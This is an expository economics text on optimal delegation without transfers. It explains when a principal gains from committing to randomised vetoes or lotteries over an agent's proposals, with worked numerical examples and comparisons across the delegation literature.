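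The example with two policies comes close to this case. In state θ1 the policy maker's payoffs from a0, a1 and a2 are 0, 1 and −3. They rise by 1 and then fall by 4, so a concave curve passes through all three points, and the policy maker does not randomise. In state θ2 the payoffs are 0, −3 and 1. No concave curve passes through these points, and the policy maker tosses a coin.

Suppose that the mild policy gave the policy maker y instead of −3 in state θ2. As long as y is below ½, the veto rule is still the best and gives ¾. Once y exceeds ½, the points in state θ2 also lie on a concave curve. The policy maker then does better to adopt the mild policy in both states, which gives (1 + y)/2, and does not need the adviser. The veto is worth having only if the mild policy is bad enough in the state that calls for the aggressive one.

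This affects how much of the result one should attribute to risk aversion. In state θ2, the adviser is indifferent between the mild policy for certain and an even chance of the aggressive policy or the status quo. The policy maker strictly prefers the gamble, valuing it at ½ and the mild policy at −3. In this comparison, the policy maker is more willing to take a risk than the adviser, and the rule's advantage over the status quo depends on that willingness. The policy maker's greater caution about new options determines only the form of the lottery.

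The caution assumption matters only when there are at least three new policies, because a strictly concave curve can pass through any two points with different values of v. Suppose a third new policy, a3, is worth 3 to the adviser. In one state, the policy maker gets 1 from a2 and −3 from a1 or a3. In the other, the policy maker gets −3 from a2, the compromise, and 1 from a1 or a3. The policy maker can adopt a2 after the first report and toss a coin between a1 and a3 after the second. The adviser expects 2 from either report, and the policy maker gets 1 every time without using the veto. The theorem does not apply, because payoffs of 1, −3 and 1 do not lie on a concave curve. Hu and Lei show with a separate counterexample that lotteries over new options can also be the better tool when the agent is more risk-averse than the principal.

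### Gaps between policies

The theorem does not cover the example that introduces it. The two new policies give the adviser 1 and 2, with nothing in between, so the third assumption fails. To give the adviser 1.5 in state θ1, the policy maker could toss a coin between the two new policies, which gives the policy maker −1. The best veto lottery would choose the aggressive policy with probability ¾ and the status quo otherwise, which gives the policy maker −2.25. The coin toss is better because no single new policy worth 1.5 to the adviser is available to replace it.

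The veto rule is still optimal in the example, because the policy maker does not want to give the adviser 1.5. A veto rule is also optimal whenever there are finitely many states and options, the concave relation holds over the new options, and the status quo is the agent's least favourite. The principal's best payoff, plotted against w, then consists of straight segments that meet only at the utilities of actual options. So one of those utilities is a best choice of w, and at that w the principal does not need to mix new options.

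If the agent does not rank the status quo last, a gap can overturn the result. Suppose the status quo is worth 1.5 to the adviser and 0 to the policy maker, and both new policies give the policy maker 1 in the good state and −10 in the bad state. Under the best rule, the policy maker keeps the status quo in the bad state and tosses a coin between the two new policies in the good state. The adviser's expected payoff is then 1.5 in both states, and the policy maker's expected payoff is ½. No veto mechanism gives the policy maker more than 0. So the assumption about gaps is most likely to matter when policies come in a few large steps and the agent prefers the current policy to some of the new ones.

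### How exact the adviser's indifference must be

State-independent preferences are the most delicate of the three assumptions. The adviser tells the truth under the veto rule only because both proposals are worth exactly the same to the adviser. A small mistake in the approval rate, in either direction, leaves the policy maker worse off than doing nothing. If the policy maker approves the aggressive policy 51 per cent of the time, the adviser proposes it in both states, and the policy maker's expected payoff is −0.51. At 49 per cent, the adviser always proposes the mild policy, and the expected payoff is −1.

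The policy maker must therefore know the adviser's tastes precisely. Suppose the adviser values the aggressive policy t times as much as the mild one, and only the adviser knows t, which could lie anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1 in either state. Then no rule can make use of the adviser's knowledge of the state. Whatever lotteries the policy maker offers, an adviser with almost any given t strictly prefers one of them to the rest and chooses it in both states. The policy maker's best payoff falls from ¾ to 0.

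A similar problem arises when advisers can only talk. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics for one well-known class of games in which the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. If the receiver is slightly unsure of those preferences, no nontrivial equilibrium survives. The 2023 paper shows that, with two states, only some equilibria survive when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the state. These results concern communication without commitment, so they don't automatically carry over to a principal who can commit.

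The veto rule in the example is safest with an adviser who always wants the aggressive policy but wants it slightly more when it is suitable. Suppose the policy is worth 2.1 to the adviser when it is suitable and 1.9 when it is not. With an even chance of approval, the adviser strictly prefers to tell the truth in both states. Any approval probability between about 0.476 and 0.526 also works, so the policy maker has some room for error and can raise the payoff to about 0.763 by choosing the top of that range. If the two values are swapped, the adviser wants the aggressive policy most when it is unsuitable, and no rule does better than the status quo.

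### In what sense the rule restricts the adviser

The policy maker bans neither new policy. In effect, the adviser chooses between two lotteries. One gives the mild policy for certain, and the other gives an even chance of the aggressive policy or no change. The adviser can't get the aggressive policy for certain, because asking for it brings a risk of veto.

The randomised veto is more restrictive than full discretion, under which the adviser would get 2 and leave the policy maker with −1. But it is less restrictive than the best rule without lotteries, which permits no new policy at all. It therefore gives a policy maker who would otherwise have to shut the adviser out a reason to allow some choice.

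To carry out the rule, the policy maker needs a chance event that neither side can influence afterwards. The policy maker could, for example, send aggressive proposals to a second committee that is known to pass half of them regardless of the state. Lotteries over policies also arise in ordinary politics. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) gives the example of a president who nominates a judge with a thin record, which amounts to offering the Senate a lottery over ideologies. Hu and Lei's theorem rules out this kind of gamble among new options under its own assumptions. But in the model of Kartik and colleagues, the party choosing from the menu has private preferences, so the theorem does not settle whether such a nominee is a good idea.

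Lotteries can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the agent's indifference. In *Random Cap* (2026), the agent's ideal option varies with the state, and the principal is unsure how likely each state is. The best randomised incentive compatible rule is then a randomly drawn upper limit on the agent's choice. This randomness protects the principal against misjudging these probabilities, whereas in the veto rule it gives the adviser a reason to report honestly.

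Hu and Lei see their theorem as explaining why organisations often let one party propose and another only accept or reject. Under the closed rule in the United States House of Representatives, members vote on a committee's bill but cannot amend it, and company boards can often turn down a proposal but not substitute their own. The theorem fits the absence of amendments well, since the principal never replaces the agent's proposal with another new option. It fits the vetoes less well, because legislators and directors usually decide after seeing the proposal and do not promise to reject a fixed share of good ones.

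Earlier work on vetoes assumed that the principal decides whether to veto only after the agent makes a proposal. As Hu and Lei recount, Dessein found that full discretion is better for the principal than a veto unless the conflict of interest is extreme, while Marino found the veto better under different assumptions about preferences and the likelihood of the states. Neither finding contradicts the theorem, which applies to a principal who can commit to a veto probability in advance.

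## The same adviser with a continuous range of policies

With only two new policies, the policy maker had little to settle beyond how often to veto the aggressive one. Hu and Lei also solve a model in which policies vary continuously, and there one can work out which policies to approve, how often to veto them, and when to give up on vetoes altogether. A new option is now a number a between −M and M, where M is some large number. One can think of a as the strength of a policy. The state θ lies between 0 and 1, and the payoffs from a new option are those of the earlier quadratic example:

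v = a, u = −(a − θ)².

The adviser (the agent) always wants a stronger policy, while the policy maker (the principal) wants its strength to match the state. The status quo gives the agent a payoff of v0 and the principal a payoff of u0 in every state. Hu and Lei assume that u0 is negative, because otherwise the principal would have no reason to change anything. They also assume at first that v0 is zero or less, so the agent likes the status quo no better than a policy of strength zero.

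### One state at a time

By the theorem on veto mechanisms, each report leads to one policy a and one veto probability p. Every report must again be worth the same amount, w, to the agent:

p·v0 + (1 − p)·a = w, and therefore p = (a − w)/(a − v0).

A stronger policy thus has to come with a higher risk of veto. As in the drawing from the previous section, the best policy to combine with a veto is the one at which the straight line from the status quo's point, (v0, u0), meets the arch −(a − θ)² with the same slope:

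(−(a − θ)² − u0)/(a − v0) = 2(θ − a).

If x stands for a − v0 and t for θ − v0, this simplifies to x² = t² + u0. The point of contact, which Hu and Lei call η(θ), is therefore

η(θ) = v0 + √((θ − v0)² + u0).

If w is below η(θ), the principal approves η(θ) just often enough to give the agent w, and vetoes the rest of the time. If w is above η(θ), the principal adopts the policy w with certainty. The principal also adopts w with certainty when (θ − v0)² + u0 is negative, because the status quo's point then lies under the arch.

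The principal still has to choose w. If the principal raises it slightly, the principal's payoff in a state without vetoes changes at the rate 2(θ − w), the slope of the arch. In a state with vetoes, it changes at the rate 2(θ − η(θ)), the slope of the straight line. Both rates are twice the gap between the state and the policy on offer in that state. At the best w these gaps average to zero, so the mean policy on offer over all states, ignoring vetoes, equals the mean state, E[θ].

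### The best rule

Call the best value of w ā. Hu and Lei prove that the best rule has two parts if (1 − v0)² + u0 is greater than (E[θ] − v0)²:

- below a cutoff state θ̄, the principal adopts the policy ā for certain;
- from θ̄ upwards, the principal approves η(θ) with probability (ā − v0)/(η(θ) − v0) and otherwise keeps the status quo.

The cutoff is the state at which η(θ) equals ā. Above it, both the approved policy and the veto probability rise with the state. If the inequality fails, the principal adopts the policy E[θ] in every state and learns nothing from the agent.

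Suppose all states are equally likely, v0 = 0 and u0 = −1/4, so that η(θ) = √(θ² − 1/4). The pooled policy ā is about 0.419 and the cutoff about 0.652. In the highest state, θ = 1, the policy is 0.866, and the principal vetoes it with probability 0.52. Across all states, the principal vetoes about 12 per cent of the time. The principal's expected payoff is about −0.065, compared with −0.083 from the best fixed policy, ½, and −0.25 from the status quo.

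Any policy up to 0.419 is certain to pass, and any policy above 0.866 is certain to fail. A policy a between these limits passes with probability 0.419/a, so 0.6 passes about 70 per cent of the time and 0.8 about 52 per cent. Every proposal in this range is therefore worth 0.419 to the agent.

That is less than the 0.5 that the adviser would get if the principal adopted the best fixed policy, so the adviser would rather the principal did not ask. The same is true whenever v0 is zero or less and the principal uses vetoes, because the policies on offer average E[θ] and ā is the lowest of them. In the example with two policies, by contrast, the adviser gained from the veto rule because the alternative was no new policy at all.

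### Why the approved policy falls short of the state

At θ = 1 the principal's ideal policy is 1, and the principal already knows from the rule that the state is 1, so approving only 0.866 seems wasteful. The alternatives, each with the veto probability that keeps the agent at 0.419, are as follows.

| Policy approved at θ = 1 | Veto probability | Principal's expected payoff at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
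| 0.419 | 0 | −0.338 |
| 0.700 | 0.40 | −0.154 |
| 0.866 | 0.52 | −0.138 |
| 1.000 | 0.58 | −0.145 |

Moving from a perfect match to a slightly weaker policy barely hurts the principal, because the arch is flat at its top. But the agent also finds the weaker policy less tempting, so the principal can veto it less often, and each veto avoided raises the principal's payoff. If the loss were simply the distance between a and θ, the arch would come to a point, and the principal would approve exactly 1.

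### When vetoes are worth using

The condition for using vetoes is equivalent to η(1) > E[θ]. If the principal starts from the best fixed policy, E[θ], a veto is most useful in the highest state, where the principal most wants a stronger policy. It helps there only if the line from the status quo touches the arch at a policy stronger than E[θ]. With equally likely states and v0 = 0, the condition is 1 + u0 > 1/4, or u0 > −3/4.

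This is a lenient requirement. At −3/4 the status quo is nine times as costly as the best fixed policy is on average. The gain from vetoes is tiny near that limit, however, as the same example shows for other values of u0:

| u0 | Pooled policy | Cutoff state | Policy approved at θ = 1 | Veto probability at θ = 1 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.320 | 0.450 | 0.949 | 0.66 | −0.039 |
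| −0.25 | 0.419 | 0.652 | 0.866 | 0.52 | −0.065 |
| −0.50 | 0.483 | 0.857 | 0.707 | 0.32 | −0.081 |
| −0.75 or lower | 0.500 | none | 0.500 | 0 | −0.083 |

Hu and Lei prove that the pattern holds in general. As the status quo becomes less bad for the principal, the principal vetoes more, approves stronger policies, and lowers both the pooled policy and the cutoff.

Two principals who are equally risk-averse over new policies can restrict the same agent to quite different degrees, because one of them finds the status quo less bad relative to a wrong policy. Suppose the principal's loss from a mismatch were k(a − θ)², with k above 1. The principal would make the same choices among new policies, risky or safe, but the best rule would become the one for a status quo worth u0/k. With u0 = −0.25 and k = 2.5, the principal would move to the first row of the table and veto two thirds of the proposals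 made in the highest state instead of half.

The more the agent dislikes the status quo, the more a veto deters the agent. With a mean state of ½, vetoes are worth using when u0 is above v0 − 3/4. If v0 is −1, they are worth using even when u0 is −1.7. A lower v0 also lets the principal approve policies closer to the state and reduces the pooled policy and the cutoff.

A milder threat can lower the veto probability in some states and raise it in others. In one of Hu and Lei's numerical examples, u0 is −0.2 and the threat becomes milder as v0 rises from −0.5 to −0.3. The cutoff rises from about 0.44 to 0.49, so the principal stops vetoing in some middling states, but the veto probability at θ = 1 rises from 0.42 to 0.47.

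### Closer alignment and less discretion

In political economy, the "ally principle" is the idea that a principal gives more freedom to an agent with more similar preferences. For example, head office sets a ceiling of 75 for the equipment manager from the first section, who wants to spend 25 too much, and would set a ceiling of 90 for a manager who wants to spend 10 too much. According to Hu and Lei, Holmström proved the principle under general conditions for interval delegation, where the agent may choose anything between two limits.

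It fails for the adviser who always wants a stronger policy. The principal's and adviser's interests are closer when the state is usually high, because the principal then usually wants a strong policy too. Yet with v0 = 0 and u0 = −1/4, the principal consults the adviser when the mean state is below 0.866, where disagreement is more likely, and imposes a fixed policy when it is above.

This is because keeping the agent honest requires the principal to veto strong proposals that suit the state. If θ averages 0.9, a fixed policy of 0.9 requires no vetoes and suits the highest state better than the 0.866 that the principal would otherwise approve. The fixed policy is badly wrong in low states, but those are rare. To do better in them, the principal would have to give the agent less in every state, including the many high ones.

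Whether the principal uses vetoes depends only on the mean of θ. If the states spread out further around the same mean, the gain from vetoes can grow, but the decision stays the same.

Hu and Lei avoid claiming that the ally principle simply reverses. When high states become more likely, the cutoff can move in either direction. With u0 = −0.2 and v0 = −0.6, it rises from 0.424 to 0.970 when the distribution of states changes from uniform to heavily concentrated near 1. For another pair of distributions, a shift towards higher states lowers the cutoff slightly, from 0.652 to 0.647.

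They attribute part of the difference to the measure of alignment. Most models that support the principle use a fixed bias, like the manager's 25, whereas here alignment depends on which states the principal expects. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the principle can also fail in models with a bias. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that it fails for small changes in a bias of intermediate size. Their best delegation sets approach Holmström's as the number of states grows. Kartik and colleagues found the reverse of the principle in bargaining with a party who can veto.

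### An agent who likes the status quo

Suppose now that v0 is at least 1, so that the agent likes the status quo at least as much as any policy the principal could want. The principal then uses the status quo as a reward in low states, to compensate the agent for admitting that only a weak policy is justified.

With equally likely states, v0 = 1 and u0 = −1/4, the solution is the mirror image of the earlier example. Above a cutoff of 0.348, the principal adopts a policy of 0.581. At θ = 0, the principal approves a policy of 0.134 with probability 0.48 and otherwise keeps the status quo. Approved policies in the low states are now stronger than the principal would ideally choose in those states, because a slightly stronger policy reduces the reward the agent needs. The principal's payoff is −0.065, as before, but the agent's expected payoff is 0.581, so the agent gains from being consulted.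 The principal does not consult the agent when the mean state is very low, here below 0.134. This fits the ally principle, since the two parties' preferences differ most there.

The problem is harder when v0 is between 0 and 1, and Hu and Lei solve only two such cases. In the first, v0 = 0.38, u0 = −0.1 and all states are equally likely. The principal adopts a policy of about 0.397 when θ is between 0.063 and 0.697 and uses vetoes on both sides of that range. Both the approved policy and the veto probability are U-shaped in θ.

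On the left arm of the U, at θ = 0, the principal sometimes approves a policy of 0.591, even though it wants the weakest possible policy and would prefer 0.397. Doing so lets it keep the status quo the rest of the time. The status quo gives the principal −0.1, compared with −0.158 from the policy 0.397, but it is worth only 0.38 to the agent, just short of the required 0.397. Keeping the status quo about 92 per cent of the time and approving 0.591 otherwise gives the agent the required 0.397 on average and the principal an expected payoff of about −0.12.

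In the second case v0 is ½, the states are again equally likely and u0 is above −1/4. The principal does not need lotteries, because the agent is indifferent between the status quo and the policy ½ and can be left to choose between them. With u0 = −0.1, the agent picks the policy ½ when θ is between 0.184 and 0.816 and the status quo in more extreme states, assuming again that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The principal's payoff is −0.058, compared with −0.083 from the policy ½ alone. A delegation set of two options can thus draw information from an agent whose preferences never change, but only because the agent happens to value both options equally.

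### A promise the principal would like to break

The promise to reject good proposals is as awkward here as in the example with two policies. With v0 = 0 and u0 = −1/4, the principal would get −0.018 from approving the policy 0.866 at θ = 1 and −0.25 from vetoing it, yet must veto it about half the time. If 0.866 were always approved, the principal's expected payoff would fall to −0.217.

Once the agent has made the proposal, both parties prefer approval, so neither has a reason to insist on the rule. This makes the promise harder to keep than one whose breach would hurt one of them.

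Without the promise, this principal gains nothing from the agent's knowledge. The principal can then only approve or veto, and decides after seeing the proposal. If the principal sometimes approves a given proposal and sometimes vetoes it, approving it must yield exactly −0.25 on average, the same as a veto. A proposal that is always vetoed also yields −0.25. The agent proposes at most one policy that is sure to pass, because it would never ask for a weaker policy when a stronger one would also pass. The principal therefore gets at most one fixed policy in some states and −0.25 in the rest. The policy ½ is never more than ½ away from the state, so it never yields less than −0.25, and no other combination does better than adopting it every time. The principal's best average payoff is −0.083.

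The whole gain of about 0.018 thus comes from being able to promise vetoes. In the example with two policies, the policy maker got 3/4 with a promise and still got 1/3 without one.

Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a weaker form of commitment, in which the principal can rule out some decisions in advance but chooses freely among the rest after hearing the agent's report. The best arrangement sorts the states into a finite number of groups, with one decision for each. These decisions all lean towards the agent's preference, and the principal would like to change them after the report. The principal still learns more than with no commitment. As in Hu and Lei's model, the principal has to accept decisions that look wrong afterwards, but here the principal can commit to them by ruling out other decisions in advance, without randomizing.

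The case with v0 = ½ needs no such promise. When the agent proposes ½, the state is in the middle range and the principal is glad to approve. In the other states, the agent can propose a policy so strong that the principal is glad to reject it.

### Vetoes decided after the proposal

The earlier research in which the principal decides whether to veto after seeing the proposal also uses a different agent, whose favourite option rises with the state, as the equipment manager's does. It treats the status quo as a point on the same scale as the other options. Suppose the manager wants to spend 10 more than demand justifies, and the budget stays at its present level of 30 if head office vetoes the proposal. If head office lets the manager spend freely, it loses 10² = 100 every time.

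The example shows why Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), found that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full discretion. If demand justifies 25, the manager would like 35, but a head office that knew this would rather stay at 30. The manager therefore has to blur the proposal. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, work out which equilibrium with a veto conveys the most information. With these numbers, the division spends

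- 30 when demand justifies between 20 and 30;
- 50 when it justifies between 30 and 50;
- 70 when it justifies between 50 and 60;
- 10 more than is justified in all other cases.

The overspend still averages 10, but it now varies, and the variance adds about 13 to head office's loss, so the veto raises the loss from 100 to about 113. Lubensky and Schmidbauer point out that another equilibrium is better for head office. In it, the manager's proposals stop at 90, and head office loses exactly 100, the same as with free spending. The case against the veto is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests, because it depends on which equilibrium the two sides play.

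In this comparison, risk aversion favors full discretion. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's result for equally likely states. Full discretion is strictly better than a veto if the agent's bias is at most a third of the distance from the status quo to the top of the scale, which in the example is (100 − 30)/3, or about 23. If the bias is larger, the veto is better, provided the principal is not too risk-averse. A biased manager with full discretion overspends by a predictable amount, while a veto makes the error uncertain, which matters more to a more risk-averse principal.

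Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto is better than delegation if it makes the agent drop poor projects and such projects are common enough. This holds for any size of conflict of interest that the model allows.

Other economists had attributed the disagreement to the status quo, which is low in Marino's model and higher in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the result depends instead on how likely the different states are. Suppose demand nearly always justifies spending between 20 and 30. The equilibrium above still holds, because the manager's incentives in each state do not depend on how common that state is, and head office draws the same conclusions from each proposal as before. Spending is now nearly always 30, so head office loses only about 33 on average, compared with 100 under free spending. A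 firm that mostly receives requests it would want to turn down should keep its veto, whatever its current budget.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply the model to a doctor who gains from overtreating and a patient who can refuse treatment. The patient is harmed by overtreatment and by worse information, since the doctor distorts the diagnosis to avoid a refusal. Health insurance makes treatment cheaper for the patient when deciding whether to accept it, which brings the patient's preferences closer to the doctor's and improves the advice. Even a risk-neutral patient can therefore gain from insurance.

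Mylovanov lets the principal choose what happens after a veto. If head office makes 90 the default budget, the manager proposes the justified sum plus 10, up to a maximum of 90. Head office prefers to approve every proposal below 90, because the default would overspend by more. The result is the same as under a ceiling of 90, with an average loss of about 87, but head office has to commit only to the default and to not rewriting proposals, without promising which ones it will approve.

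Mylovanov proves that the principal can reach every outcome of every delegation set in this way. The main condition is that the agent must not want too much in low states and too little in high ones. The United States Congress sometimes sets such defaults. Mylovanov cites the 2006 appropriations for the Department of Homeland Security, which gave 340 million dollars to a system for tracking foreign visitors but froze 160 million of it until congressional committees approved a spending plan.

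Choosing the default well does not generally make the randomised veto work. Mylovanov's result covers only rules without lotteries, and Mylovanov explains that it does not hold in general when lotteries are allowed, because a risk-averse principal who has heard the proposal would rather pick one option than randomise.

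## When the agent is the more risk-averse party

The theorem on veto mechanisms rules out gambles among new options because they hurt the principal more than the agent. If they hurt the agent more, the principal can use them to deter exaggeration without involving the status quo. *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers* (Kovac and Mylovanov, 2006) describes a case in which such gambles bring the principal arbitrarily close to the outcome she would get if she knew the state. Hu and Lei use essentially the same example to show the limit of their theorem.

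### A gamble that only the agent minds

Options are numbers up to 1, including negative ones, and the state θ lies between 0 and 1. The payoffs are

u = −|a − θ|, v = −(1 − a)².

The agent always wants 1, and the principal wants a to match the state. The principal's loss is the distance between a and θ, so among options below θ only the average matters to the principal. The agent's loss is a squared distance, which makes a small chance of a very low option painful. Below θ, u equals 1 − θ − √(−v), which is a convex transformation of v, so the agent is the more risk-averse party there. (Between θ and 1 the transformation is decreasing and concave, but the lotteries below never use those options.)

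After a report of θ, let the principal choose θ itself nearly always, and θ − d with probability ε/d, where ε is a small number. The average option is then θ − ε. Since the option never exceeds θ, the principal's expected loss is exactly ε. The agent's expected loss is

(1 − θ)² + 2ε(1 − θ) + εd.

The principal sets d for each report so that this sum always equals (1 + ε)². Every report is then equally good for the agent, so the agent has no reason to lie. With ε = 0.01, the lotteries are as follows.

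| Reported state | Usual option | Rare option | Probability of the rare option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −75.5 | 0.00013 |
| 1 | 1 | −101.0 | 0.00010 |

The principal loses 0.01 in every state, whereas the best fixed option, ½, would lose it 0.25 on average if all states are equally likely. The agent is worse off, with an expected loss of 1.02 in every state compared with 0.25 under the fixed option, and might well refuse to take part if it could.

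In the drawing of the agent's utility against the principal's, the options below θ now lie on a curve that sags beneath the straight line from θ to the lowest available option. This line gets flatter as the lowest option moves further from θ. When θ = 1 and the lowest option is −101, reducing the agent's utility by one unit along it lowers the principal's by only about 1/102.

### What the near-perfect rule depends on

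The rule requires extreme options. If options had to lie between 0 and 1, the best lotteries over them would reduce the average loss only from 0.25 to about 0.194. The principal would adopt 0.46 in all states below 0.46 and, in higher states, randomize between θ and option 0, in effect a veto. If options could be as low as −10, the average loss would be about 0.047.

The principal must also know the agent's utility exactly. If the agent's loss were the distance from 1, raised to the power 2.1 instead of 2, the agent would fear the rare options too much and always report 0. With a power of 1.9, the agent would fear them too little and always report 1. Either way, the principal's average loss would be about 0.51, twice that of the fixed option.

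The lottery also depends on the agent believing that the principal will carry it out. About once in ten thousand reports of θ = 1, the principal has to adopt −101, a loss of 102 for the principal and more than 10,000 for the agent, when both would prefer almost anything else. An agent who doubts that the principal would do this expects only the usual option and reports 1. The randomised veto has the same weakness, but it only requires the principal to accept the status quo, and this happens often enough for the agent to see that the threat is real.

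Finally, the principal must not mind large errors. If the principal's loss were the square of the distance, the lottery would give a loss of 1.02 instead of 0.01 at θ = 1, while the fixed option ½ would never give a loss above 0.25.

### Quadratic losses on both sides

An agent can be risk-averse without upsetting the theorem. In a version of their paper from October 2022, Hu and Lei gave the agent the payoff

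v = −(1 − γ)(1 − a) − γ(1 − a)²,

with γ between 0 and 1, and kept the principal's payoff at −(a − θ)². They proved that for any incentive compatible mechanism there is a veto mechanism at least as good for the principal. At γ = 1 this agent has exactly the tastes of the agent in the absolute-loss example. Only the principal has changed, and the principal's payoff is now

u = −(1 − θ)² + 2(1 − θ)√(−v) + v,

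a concave transformation of v. The useful comparison is therefore between the two parties, and an agent's risk aversion on its own does not tell the principal which lottery to use.

Kovac and Mylovanov also found that the principal does best without any lottery when both parties have quadratic losses and the distribution of states and the agent's bias together meet a regularity condition. Their result covers agents like the equipment manager, whose favourite option rises with the state. If the agent wants θ + b, a unit of variance adds the same amount to each party's expected loss.

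Let μ(θ) be the average option after a report of θ and τ(θ) its variance. Where these change smoothly, truthful reporting requires

τ′(θ) = 2(θ + b − μ(θ))·μ′(θ).

If the agent gets θ + b, the bracket is zero and no variance is needed. If the principal holds the average option below θ + b but lets it rise with the report, the variance must rise too, or the agent would exaggerate. With lotteries, the principal can therefore lower the average option in low states, but only by adding risk in high states. This can be worthwhile only if high states are much rarer than low ones.

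The regularity condition excludes that case. For a constant bias b, the condition holds if F(θ) + b·f(θ) never falls as θ rises, where F(θ) is the probability that the state is at most θ and f is the density. When all states are equally likely, f is constant and the condition holds, so head office cannot improve on the equipment manager's ceiling by randomizing.

Lotteries can become useful again when the agent makes several decisions at once. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, all losses are quadratic but decisions can carry different weights. The best rule may then need lotteries, and it can confine them to a decision with the lowest weight, even one on which both parties want the same thing. As in the absolute-loss example, the principal places the risk where it does little harm.

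### A sure budget or a risky one

A gamble can also separate agents who differ in their attitude to risk. Miller, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Solomonic separation*, study a head office that hands out budgets to divisions. A division that receives x produces a benefit V(x), and the head office gets V(x) − x, because it also pays for the budget. Divisions care only about V, so they always want more money. Some are more productive than others, and only the division itself knows how productive it is.

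The model rests on two conditions:

- an extra unit of money yields more in a productive division than in an unproductive one, at least for budgets so large that the unproductive one would waste it, in the sense that V′ is at most 1;
- the productive division has the lower coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −V″/V′, at every budget.

Suppose that spending x gives the productive division a benefit of 40√x and the unproductive one a benefit of 400 − 10,000/x. The head office would like to spend until the last unit spent yields one unit of benefit, which means 400 for the productive division and 100 for the unproductive one. If it let each division choose between those two sums, both would choose 400.

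The head office can now offer a choice between a certain budget of 100 and a lottery that pays 400 with probability 0.99 and about 1.33 otherwise. The unproductive division is indifferent, because a budget of 1.33 would be so bad for it that even a 1% chance offsets the likely gain. The productive division much prefers the lottery, which gives it an expected benefit of 792, against 400 from the certain budget. The head office's expected surplus from the productive division is 396.4, compared with 400 if the head office could recognise such divisions. If it cuts the chance of the bad outcome to one in a thousand and the bad budget to 0.13, the surplus rises to 399.6.

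Miller and colleagues prove that the head office can get as close as it likes to the ideal when the unproductive division's benefit falls without limit as its budget shrinks, and falls faster than the productive division's. Their formal proposition requires only that the ratio of the two marginal benefits grow without limit, which is not quite enough. If the unproductive division's benefit were 126.5 times the fourth root of x, the ratio would meet this condition, but the division's benefit from a budget of zero would be zero, so the head office would need a 29 per cent chance of paying nothing to deter it from taking a lottery with a prize of 400.

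When the head office cannot reach the ideal, it can still separate the divisions, but it must give the unproductive division more than its ideal sum and the productive one less, even when the productive one wins. If the unproductive division is also more averse to downside risk, the losing prize is the smallest budget the rules allow. The head office may then do better to give every division the same budget when most are productive. A single budget is also best if the productive divisions are less risk-tolerant than the unproductive ones.

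The head office is more risk-averse than either kind of division in the loose sense that its payoff is a concave transformation of the division's. Its payoff is V minus the money needed to produce V, and that cost grows ever faster as V rises. Yet its best rule can involve a gamble between two new budgets. The theorem on veto mechanisms would rule out such a gamble, but it does not apply here because it requires the agent's utility to be the same in every state. Both kinds of division rank sure budgets alike but rank lotteries differently, and the head office uses that difference.

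Whether productive agents are more tolerant of risk is an empirical question. For firms, Miller and colleagues argue that a talented manager makes the first few workers productive and also keeps up the gains as more workers arrive, so benefits start higher and flatten more slowly. To study individuals spending money on themselves, they surveyed 339 students in Zurich and at Harvard. Each student stated the largest percentage of their income they would risk losing on a coin toss that could double it. The average was 26 per cent. The students then compared how much pleasure they and a peer of similar means would take in a windfall of 50 or 500,000 francs or dollars.

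Those who expected to enjoy the money more than their peers also accepted larger losses. The rank correlation had a p-value of 0.05 for the small windfall and below 0.01 for the large one. Miller and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, since it relies on introspection by students with no money at stake. It also doesn't concern the divisions of a firm. The correlation for the large windfall is partly automatic, because someone whose utility flattens slowly will both tolerate more risk and gain more from a fortune. The small windfall is a better test of the first condition, but the evidence from it is weaker.

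### Preparing for the worst state

Two papers from 2026 find a use for lotteries when the parties' losses are both quadratic and the principal does not know how likely the states are. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, the principal's payoff is −(a − yP(θ))² and the agent's is −(a − yA(θ))². Both favourite options, yP and yA, rise with the state, and the gap between them may grow or shrink. *Delegation without Priors*, which merges this work with an independent project, concentrates on the payoffs

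u = −(a − θ)², v = −(a − θ − b)²,

with b between 0 and 1. With these payoffs, maximising the lowest expected payoff and minimising the largest regret come to the same thing, because a principal who knew the state would lose nothing.

Without lotteries, the largest loss is at least b² or ¼, whichever is smaller. Any fixed menu that responds to the agent's information exposes the principal to the full bias in some state, and the best rule that ignores this information is to impose ½. The best random rule does better. For b = ½, it has the following averages and variances.

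| State | Average option | Variance | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.25 | 0.598 | 0.045 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.166 |

The variance acts as money burning, a loss to both parties that benefits neither. In low states, the lottery's average option is far above the state, but its variance is small. As the state rises, this gap shrinks and the variance grows just enough to keep the principal's loss constant. Above 1 − b, which is ½ here, the principal assigns the same lottery to every report, because responding further would require too much variance.

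The principal can produce these averages and variances without asking for a report. The agent may always choose a default option, 0.408 in the example. Options just above it, up to 0.592, are always off limits. Above 0.592, the principal sometimes offers an interval with randomly drawn ends. In an equivalent procedure, the principal first announces the lower end, and the agent either keeps the default or applies for the interval. If the agent applies, a lottery either grants the interval or leaves the agent with the default. This resembles the randomised veto, except that the agent here wants more in higher states and chooses freely from the interval once the principal has granted it.

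The same rule remains optimal if the principal knows only that the bias is at most b. When the bias varies with the state, McGovern and colleagues find that the optimal rule has up to three regions. If the bias is upward, small in low states and growing, the agent gets their favourite option in low states, calibrated lotteries in intermediate states, and a common lottery in all high states. If the agent responds too weakly to the state, wanting too much in low states and too little in high ones, the principal randomises even in the state where the two agree, because a sure compromise there would tempt agents in other states to falsely report that state.

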